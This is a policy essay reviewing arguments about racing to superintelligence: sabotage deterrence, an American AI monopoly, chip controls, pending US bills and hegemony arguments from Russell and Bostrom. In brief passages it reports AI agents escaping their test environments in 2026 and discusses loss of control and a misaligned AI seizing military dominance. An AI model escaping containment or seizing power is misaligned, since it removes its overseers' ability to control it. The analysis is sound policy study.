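*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that one state could win a decisive lead and argues that racing is most dangerous in that case. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they think advocates of racing need: superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it, and states are rational and understand this. They argue that three dangers follow.

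If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, an American project to build it would threaten the survival of China and Russia. They would have to act before it succeeded, while they could still resist. A limited attack on data centres or chip plants might look less dangerous to them than waiting. Without good security, rivals could steal the research and the United States would lose its lead, but good security would give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war.

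**Loss of control.** AI that could overpower every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. Pursuing a decisive lead makes such an escape more likely, because a state can get far ahead before others respond only if its AI improves very quickly, which leaves little time to test each new system or fix methods that stop working. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state has a decisive advantage only if it remains in control of its AI. A state that sets off an intelligence explosion to gain this advantage could therefore lose it by losing control of the AI.

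**Concentration of power at home.** The few executives, officials or project leaders in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. They could use it to end the democracy that an American victory was meant to protect, for example by staging a coup. A race would also push the government to work quickly and in secret, depriving legislators and courts of the time and information they need to set limits.

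A project would have to survive these three dangers in turn. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all three would be 51 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the link between speed and loss of control is a reasonable inference, but nobody has measured it. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would put the chance of surviving the second danger much higher.

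Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational government might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But it would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, so the advantage of racing depends heavily on whether diplomacy and verification could work.

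These arguments leave only a narrow case for an all-out race. If AI can't give a decisive advantage, a country that comes second can recover, so there is less reason to take large risks to come first. Racing is most dangerous when such an advantage is possible. A government could instead aim for a general lead in technology without a crash programme to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman treat this as a separate policy. It would provoke rivals much less, as long as they could distinguish it from a race to superintelligence.

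### Whether rivals have to share the racer's beliefs

War is the only one of the three dangers that depends on what rival governments think about superintelligence. An AI could escape its makers, or a president could misuse it, even if China's government did not know about the project.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build superintelligence cannot count on its rivals being unaware of what the technology could do. If the rivals have not recognised this, they are not racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race against them. This overlooks that American leaders might expect China to recognise the danger later, and race in the hope of finishing first.

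One weakness of that hope is that the best evidence that superintelligence was possible would be an American project close to building it. Rivals might ignore the project for years and then become alarmed just as it approached success, when they had the least time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues think that a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

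Before that point, they see reasons to doubt that one state would attack another's AI research. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to stop the work. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not. The Cuban missile crisis, however, showed that American leaders would risk nuclear war to prevent what they saw as a dangerous shift in power.

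China may prefer other options to an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that it might let the United States lead and obtain the results through espionage, expecting to put AI to better use. An attack would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Chinese beliefs are changing, though. In November 2026, the Party's theoretical journal warned of an intelligence explosion, the process that could make an American lead decisive. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, China could still attack out of a mistaken fear of such a lead.

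Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Her concern about uncertainty is reasonable, but competitors have strong reasons to hide their methods and progress. A fast race would probably make the uncertain period shorter but more confusing.

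### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue instead that the danger of attack will deter every major power from bidding for dominance if each can disable its rivals' most threatening AI projects. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would respond to a threatening project in steps, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

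They think this already roughly describes the current situation, because large data centres are visible and hard to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage could be the default. Such a standoff could postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations. It would also make a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence self-defeating, since rivals could see the site from space and would act before the project succeeded.

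States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both the United States and China do, so sabotage between them would be far more dangerous. Three objections also follow from the way AI differs from nuclear weapons.

#### Red lines

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A government would have to decide which model, training run or research project was threatening enough to sabotage, and its rival would have to know that decision in advance. Mueller notes that a precise red line lets an opponent go right up to it. A vague one might deter more, but an opponent could more easily provoke an attack by accident. Leaders dislike promising a specific response, and the United States and Russia have both failed to carry out such threats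 in the past decade.

Each side must also believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a government that sees AI as an ordinary commercial technology won't expect anyone to attack a data centre over it. The threat would then fail to deter that government, and an attack would look like unprovoked aggression. MAIM therefore depends on shared beliefs even more than the Manhattan Trap does.

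#### Visibility

Saboteurs have to find a project to stop it, and small or scattered sites would be as hard for them to find as for inspectors. Progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, and destroying one site wouldn't stop that. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that deterrence would at most delay superintelligence. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve safety research or negotiate an agreement.

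A government that cannot see clearly what its rival is doing might also attack a data centre that serves ordinary customers, wrongly believing that the rival is training a superintelligence there. A victim of covert sabotage may not know whether anyone attacked it or whom to blame, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. A state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, so sabotage is tempting.

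#### Escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that cyberattacks will make physical attacks unnecessary, but cyberattacks may not remain effective enough. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they could reliably stop a rival's AI programme, and developers may use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit. If cyberattacks and other covert methods stopped working, a state that wanted to keep threatening its rival's programme would have only military force left. The rival could well respond to a missile attack on a data centre with missiles of its own.

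Threatening to retaliate in kind would often be a poor deterrent against attacks on data centres, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the trailing state might not believe that the leader would risk a wider war over damaged data centres.

Fearon's argument also weakens the threat. If China were confident that its nuclear weapons would protect it from an American superintelligence, it would have less reason to risk war to prevent one. It would still have a reason to stop a project that might escape human control, since nuclear weapons would not protect it from that.

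Racing also risks escalation, and *Against racing to AGI* does not decide whether racing or mutual sabotage is more likely to lead to nuclear war. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They also suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that governments would not have to guess which data centres were dangerous. A stable standoff would then need much of the same verification as a treaty.

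## What happens to safety if only one country can advance AI

In an *AI monopoly*, only one country can advance the most capable AI, though others can still use AI and run the models they already have. No country has such a monopoly today, but the United States is the obvious candidate because it leads in both models and chips. The scenario is worth considering because people who defend rushing AI development usually cite a foreign rival, and a monopolist would have none. If developers in that country would still cut corners on safety, rivalry between states is only part of the problem.

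### Four ways a monopoly could arise

Frontier AI could become so expensive that only one country's companies could afford to develop it. Other countries would then have been outcompeted rather than blocked, and most would probably buy access while subsidising a local alternative. China might accept this for a time, since Chan finds its policymakers more interested in efficient models and widespread use than in AGI.

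*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) takes this route much further and describes how one country could come to control more than 99 per cent of world output. The mechanism is *superexponential* growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if the larger one grows faster, its early lead widens by itself. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 99 per cent in about 25 years, or about nine if its output doubled every year.

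*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, which Davidson calls speculative, leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. One reader commented that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a long enough head start, provided that the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. That assumption is doubtful, because those countries would be losing their share of the world economy. Such growth would also require the leader to deploy AI as fast as it could, leaving little room for caution.

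Denying other countries chips would make them more resentful. Their engineers would still know how to build advanced AI, and their governments would have a strong reason to develop their own chip industries, as China's has done. If those efforts succeeded, the monopoly would end.

A state could also stop its rivals by force, if it survived the war that a preventive attack might start. Defeated countries would hide whatever research they could continue. The victor would expect revenge and want better AI to guard against it, so the military pressure to develop AI quickly could continue after the race ended.

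Other countries might instead agree to stop advancing AI in return for access to the leader's models, a share of the profits or a right to inspect its laboratories. They could resume their own work if the leader broke its promises, which would give them some influence over how carefully it proceeded. This arrangement would do the most for safety, but it requires verification and trust that rival states lack today.

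### How far the world is from a monopoly

The United States is closest to a monopoly in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

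The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in total AI compute at about nine to one, while Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap in models is smaller still. Wang thinks American laboratories lead by six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months after the latest American restrictions. These estimates are consistent with Casper and Mindermann's range of three to twelve months for open-weight models. All of them may understate the American lead, because American companies have not released some of their strongest models.

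Chinese companies have stayed this close with so little compute partly by using American technology. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories took action against all three.

The government's part was an export rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule also makes it harder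 for chip plants to treat unapproved companies' designs as unrestricted. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls.

The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and enforcement has been a problem. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about this, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

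American policy has also changed often enough to make a lasting monopoly doubtful. In a 2025 forecast, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Approving sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, would reduce the ratio to less than four. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

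#### Chinese chips

Without foreign chips, China depends mainly on Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of the specialised memory that AI chips need accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but expects Nvidia to get much more computing power from each unit of memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

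Even a small supply of chips can support serious work. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the technology news site TechNode. Serving users is easier than training a frontier model, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to use Chinese chips for training too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese internet company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. China also has plenty of electricity, which can make up for inefficient chips, though not for a shortage of them. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think this electricity could help China narrow the gap.

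#### Foreign suppliers

The United States could not sustain a monopoly alone. American companies design the leading chips but cannot produce them without Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also includes raw materials, gas turbines and older kinds of chips in the AI supply chain. A government that controlled one of these supplies could demand safety rules, or simply better terms, from Washington. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) therefore treats the lead in AI infrastructure as something democracies would have to build together.

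#### Whether China only follows

A weak form of monopoly may already exist. If Chinese laboratories advance mainly by learning from public American models, they will slow down when those models stop improving. *America First*, a blog post on proposals to slow AI development, suggests that the United States could then slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The post describes this as speculation and relies largely on comments from social media. It also notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, so they can do more than copy. Researchers could test the idea by measuring how much of each new Chinese model's ability comes from American models. If nearly all of it does, an American pause would work much like a monopoly, but if half does, China would continue more slowly and eventually take the lead.

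### What a monopoly could improve

Developers could take longer to test a model if no foreign competitor were about to release an equivalent. Extra months would help because some dangerous behaviour shows up only after long use or when testers try something new. The time would help most if researchers used it to fix the methods that produced the behaviour, since a delay in which nobody learns anything only postpones the danger.

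A monopolist could go as slowly as it liked, so it could move computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. Parrack's figures suggest that even a partial lead leaves room for this. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. Research speed would then rise roughly with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29 per cent of its compute and devote the rest to safety, security and serving customers. If it used 57 per cent for research, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast as its rival.

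Caution may also slow development less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026. A developer that avoided such setbacks by working more steadily might lose little or no time overall.

Regulation would become simpler because one government would have legal authority over every frontier developer. It could require the same tests of all of them, send its own inspectors without a rival's permission, and punish violations in its own courts. It also would not need a neutral data centre to protect military secrets.

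Fewer companies would also be in a position to make a fatal mistake. Suppose six companies are working at the frontier, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the chance that at least one does, and how it changes if there are fewer companies or if each takes twice the risk.

| Companies at the frontier | Each has a 5% risk | Each has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
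| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 26% | 47% |

If the monopoly removed three foreign companies and left three American ones, the total risk would fall from 26 to 14 per cent. But if the remaining three raced each other hard enough to double each company's risk, the total would rise to 27 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. If they all used the same flawed training method, they could fail together, and removing some of them would reduce the risk less.

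### What a monopoly would leave unsolved or make worse

If only the United States could advance AI, American companies would still compete with each other. In the moratorium model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the risk of disaster approached zero as one state's lead grew without limit, but the model treated the state as a single player. A real government has to make Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold back at the same time.

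If only one country could advance AI, competition among its companies could become fiercer. With no foreign companies at the frontier, the winner could sell the best AI to the entire world, so investors would pay more for a chance at that prize. Although the companies could no longer tell legislators that a delay would let China win, they could still truthfully tell shareholders that it would let a competitor win.

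Outside checks would weaken. Foreign researchers without frontier models of their own would have fewer ways to test American safety claims, and their governments would have less bargaining power. Customers could no longer switch to a comparable foreign product. The monopolist could preserve some of these checks by giving foreign scientists access to its models, but it could withdraw that access whenever their findings were embarrassing.

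Independent development also provides a fallback. When the safeguards on American models prevented Hugging Face from using them against an intruder, the company turned to an open Chinese model. If the world relied on one country's models, a hidden flaw in a widely used training method could disable hospitals, banks and government offices everywhere at once, and they would have no independently built system to switch to.

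Whether a monopoly on AI development is safer depends on the kind of mistake being considered. Having several independent developers makes it easier to recover from a mistake that is limited in scale, but it doesn't help after one that nobody survives, and each developer adds another chance of making that mistake. Someone who worries mainly about extinction will see more benefit in a monopoly than someone who worries mainly about crashes, fraud and misuse.

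### Whether the monopolist would regulate

Binding government limits would make the domestic race between companies much less dangerous, and a monopoly would remove the most familiar objection to such limits, that they would give China an advantage. Congress is already considering such limits while China still competes, and its deliberations give some idea of the other obstacles.

As of 4 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what they require before the government resorts to blocking a model.

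| Bill | Who examines the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, testing before internal use as well as release, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

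Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI development. Its regulator could limit how fast companies increase capabilities or the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers matter because a company can race without releasing anything, by using each model internally to build the next. The MONITOR Act mainly requires approval before release, which would come too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

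The bills suggest that regulation is possible even with a foreign rival. Some of the pressure to regulate does not depend on China. The bills' sponsors acted after incidents over the summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited those incidents in a September letter to Senate leaders and argued that companies' promises of openness were "ultimately only voluntary". A poll commissioned by the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

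Several obstacles to AI safety regulation do not depend on foreign competition. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blamed congressional inaction for past failures to regulate social media, an industry in which American companies long had little foreign competition. Schiff, the senator who later introduced the MONITOR Act, was glad that AI companies now wanted regulation, but they may want a mild kind. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than with no bill.

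Losing a rival could also remove one reason to regulate. Representative Jay Obernolte presented the original FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a country with no challenger, people would make less use of the argument that regulation helps the country stay ahead, and of the opposite argument that it helps rivals catch up.

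The executive branch can act faster than Congress. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already handles releases. But a later president can drop a policy that is not in law. If only the United States could advance AI, it would probably still check finished models, since voters and companies can both accept that. It is much less clear that it would limit the speed of development, because such limits directly reduce what its most valuable companies can earn.

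### A 12-month lead in practice

Suppose an American company, A, is ready to train a model that could escape human control. Researchers know how to make it safe, but the work takes 8 months. The nearest foreign developer could train a similar model in 12 months, but another American company, B, could do so in 2 months.

The country has enough time for A to finish the safety work with four months to spare. But A's managers know that B will be ready in two months, and no law prevents B from going ahead. If A does all eight months of safety work, B can train the dangerous model six months before A finishes. A may therefore do only two months of the work and then start training. It may even skip those two months, since waiting that long would use up its entire lead over B.

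Binding rules change this because they apply to both companies. If the government requires each company to complete the programme before training, A finishes it in month 8. B becomes ready in month 2, starts the programme then, and finishes in month 10. A keeps its two-month lead, and both finish before the foreign developer is ready.

| Situation | Time A can wait without losing its lead | The 8-month programme |
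|---|---|---|
| 12-month national lead, no binding rules | 2 months | A quarter complete |
| 12-month national lead, binding rules | 12 months | Complete, with 4 months to spare |
| Monopoly, no binding rules | 2 months | A quarter complete |
| Monopoly, binding rules | No foreign deadline | Complete, however long it takes |

Without rules, a monopoly gives A no more time than the 12-month lead did, because B sets the deadline that matters to A. With rules, a monopoly gives much more time. A monopolist could complete a three-year safety programme, which would be impossible within a 12-month lead.

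The rules must also take effect in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on the day A became ready, the foreign developer would catch up six months before most of the rules applied. A monopolist would have no foreign developer catching up, but A and B could both have trained the model long before most of the rules applied. The Commerce Secretary could prevent this only by halting them under the bill's emergency power, which would be available almost immediately.

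A government could instead end the domestic contest by merging the companies' work. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, think a single project might reduce racing among Western developers and be easier to protect from spies. They are unsure how it would affect China, because a faster American project might discourage China or make it speed up. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

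If only one country can advance AI, uncertainty about China no longer affects the case for merging its companies. A merger would improve security and reduce racing, but it would also concentrate power. Binding rules can stop the race between companies A and B without merging them, while keeping two groups of researchers who can check each other's work and provide a fallback if one fails. A merger is attractive mainly if the government can't enforce rules on separate companies, but a government that weak might not be able to control a single large project either.

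### When the lead leaks away

The example assumed that the foreign developer would need 12 months, but published research could shorten that. If American papers let it work 1.5 times as fast, it would be ready in 8 months, just as A finished its safety programme and before B did. If they let it work twice as fast, it would be ready in 6 months, before even A had finished. Companies could keep their methods secret, but outside researchers would then find it harder to notice mistakes, and safety techniques would spread more slowly.

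Theft could end the lead at once. Suppose A has already trained the model and is holding it back during the safety work, and spies have a 5 per cent chance of stealing it each month. The chance of getting through eight months without a theft is then 66 per cent. At 10 per cent a month, it is 43 per cent.

Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American laboratories time to improve their security, which is not on course to be strong enough against a state. If A spent the first four months reducing the monthly risk from 10 to 2 per cent, its chance of getting through all eight months would rise from 43 to about 61 per cent. Securing its systems before training the model would raise the chance further.

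The reader who commented on Davidson's essay expects leaks to become rarer as AI takes over research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and human spies would have nobody to recruit. Even then, someone could copy the model file, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 are a reason not to assume that AIs doing the research would always keep secrets.

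A country with few chips that stole the monopolist's model might be unable to train a successor, but it could run the model without its safeguards. A monopoly on advancing AI would therefore not prevent other countries from having dangerous AI. If the stolen model could also do AI research, the thief might use it to start advancing AI again and end the monopoly.

Better training methods would have a similar effect over time, even if nobody stole anything. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of the Horinger site. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a site like Horinger could do what Colossus 2 does today in 3.8 years. If it fell by two-thirds every year, that would take 2.4 years. The leader would have built more capable models by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous. A monopolist that relied on denying chips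 to others would therefore have to keep tightening its controls, or use the time to prepare the world for other countries being able to build today's most dangerous models.

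## The argument that only a stable hegemon could produce good outcomes

A lasting monopoly on AI could give one country more time for safety work. Some people go further and conclude that humanity can survive its own inventions only if one power is strong enough to keep everyone else from misusing them. The full argument has five premises:

1. Advanced technology will make catastrophic harm cheap, and defences against it will be inadequate.
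2. Only lasting, enforced restraint can prevent that harm.
3. Rival powers cannot enforce restraint on one another indefinitely.
4. A stable hegemon can enforce it.
5. The hegemon would use its power well enough for the outcome to be good.

The argument needs premises 1 to 3 to show that a hegemon is necessary, because if any of them is false, the world could turn out well without one. It also needs premises 4 and 5 to show that a hegemon could produce good outcomes. If either is false, a hegemon might fail to prevent disaster or might be a disaster itself.

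Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises rule out a world in which rivals police each other, but states could also create a world government by consent or enforce a treaty through a coalition. At most, the premises show that the world needs an enforcer nobody can defy. Anyone who wants that enforcer to be a single state has to explain why the alternatives are unachievable.

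### Hobbes, Russell and the atomic bomb

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about individuals. He thought people without a government live in a war of all against all, and can escape it only by submitting to a sovereign with absolute and undivided power. Hobbes did not call for a sovereign over states. He observed in *Leviathan* that kings are always armed against each other, but their subjects can still work and prosper.

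Modern weapons made that protection much less reliable. *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that every valid argument Hobbes gave for government is also an argument for international government. Russell wrote in 1945 that as long as states fight each other, "only inefficiency can preserve the human race".

Russell (1945) worked out most of the argument in *The Atomic Bomb*, written within days of the destruction of Hiroshima. He proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, which would control the world's uranium and have enough soldiers to guard it. He feared that this was Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other. A less desirable possibility was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly to disarm every country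 that would not join it in a close alliance, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. He doubted that the United States would do this either. His last hope was that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish a "peaceful hegemony".

Over the next few years Russell urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that this was a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, had already argued that a conditional call for war is nearly the same as an unconditional one when the condition is that a state give up its sovereignty. Albert Einstein wanted a world government too, but thought that if the Soviet Union refused to join, other countries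 should form one without it and keep trying to persuade it to join.

Lackey also shows that Russell was wrong about the military facts. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. An American attack would have killed a great many Russians and left the Red Army free to occupy Western Europe. Russell could not have known the size of the arsenal, because it was secret. But he wrongly assumed that a monopoly on a new weapon was enough to impose peace, and a government with a lead in AI could make the same mistake.

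The plan lost its basis when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. Russell increasingly looked to the United Nations instead, but in lectures in Sydney he still held that the only sure safeguard of peace was an international authority with exclusive control of all major weapons (Russell, 1950).

### Bostrom on singletons and vulnerable worlds

Nick Bostrom extended the argument to technologies not yet invented. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. It can therefore stop arms races and solve other problems that independent states may be unable to solve.

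A singleton does not have to be a state. Bostrom counts a moral code that people everywhere enforce on each other as one, so an argument for a singleton is not necessarily an argument for a hegemon. He thinks humanity will probably form a singleton eventually, but also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad".

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, for example, cities would not have lasted long.

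The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security is at stake.
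- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for more than a decade.

The remedy for a civilization-destroying technology would depend on the kind of danger it posed. If it let individuals destroy cities, each state would need extremely effective policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious activity, and thinks this could cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If the danger came from states that could win by striking first, the remedy would be global governance. Some dangers would require both. Bostrom accepts that, in theory, one superpower could provide the global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution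 on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom's argument is the strongest support in the literature for premises 1 and 2, but it depends on the hypothesis being true. He leaves that open, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies, so he doesn't weigh his reason for more global power against the objections to it.

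### A version for the age of AI

A 2026 essay takes up the argument by asking what would have to happen for no single power ever to prevail. Hostile states would have to keep building better AI and pointing weapons at each other forever. Either no state would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, or every state that did would choose not to. The essay argues that this is possible but unlikely. It predicts that a country, a coalition or a misaligned AI will gain a worldwide military monopoly, probably within a lifetime.

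The essay presents this prospect as unwelcome and favors an agreement among governments to pause AI development now. But if a country or coalition wins a monopoly, the essay recommends that it stop developing AI for a long time, since it would no longer have a rival to race against. Large numbers of AIs about as capable as human experts might be enough to keep the peace, and it should be easier to make them trustworthy for that narrow task than to align a superintelligence. The essay therefore predicts dominance and recommends how to use it, but does not argue that dominance is the only way to reach a good outcome.

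Several readers disagreed with parts of the essay. One thought the dominant power would probably care more about keeping its position than about improving the world, so a long pause could turn into permanent stagnation. Another thought it would be simpler and safer to campaign for a pause today. A third doubted the prediction and cited Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. Ngo suspects that a world with one dominant power seems natural partly because people find centralised solutions easier to imagine.

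### Whether defences would be inadequate

In computer security, attackers often have the advantage. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The chance that they find the same one is only 1 per cent, so the attacker will almost certainly have a way in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who study competition between advanced AIs, note that the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. If the defender repairs 90 of the flaws and the attacker finds 10, the chance that all 10 have already been repaired is 33 per cent. That chance rises to 90 per cent if the defender repairs 99 flaws, and to 100 per cent if the defender repairs them all.

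AI could bring defenders much closer to finding every software flaw, since new models have already greatly increased the number that people find in some critical software. But this helps only if owners install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. Finding every flaw also requires the supply to be limited, but developers add new ones as they write new code.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A company can patch millions of computers in a day, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months, and nobody can redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses. An attacker could also release two pathogens at once, so defenders would have to prepare for combinations as well as single threats.

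The premise that defences will be inadequate can be true even if most of them work, because a single catastrophic weapon without an adequate defence is enough to make it true. Suppose ten dangerous technologies appear, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being adequately defended against. The chance of adequate defences against all ten is only about 35 per cent.

People may also reject a defence that works. The 2026 essay describes its author once asking a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligence would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher first suggested large, comfortable bunkers, then protective nanobots injected into everyone. The author expects voters to ask why the government doesn't stop the weapons programme instead. One reader replied that people might accept protection built into their surroundings, such as ultraviolet light that kills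 germs in the air. Ultraviolet light would be much easier to accept than an injection, but it would help mainly against germs that spread through indoor air.

Defence might therefore be adequate for computer networks but not for pathogens. Whether it is adequate also depends on timing. Bostrom recommends trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they counter. Governments and researchers can do this to some extent without a hegemon, but nobody can guarantee that protection will always come first.

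### Whether only enforced restraint would prevent disaster

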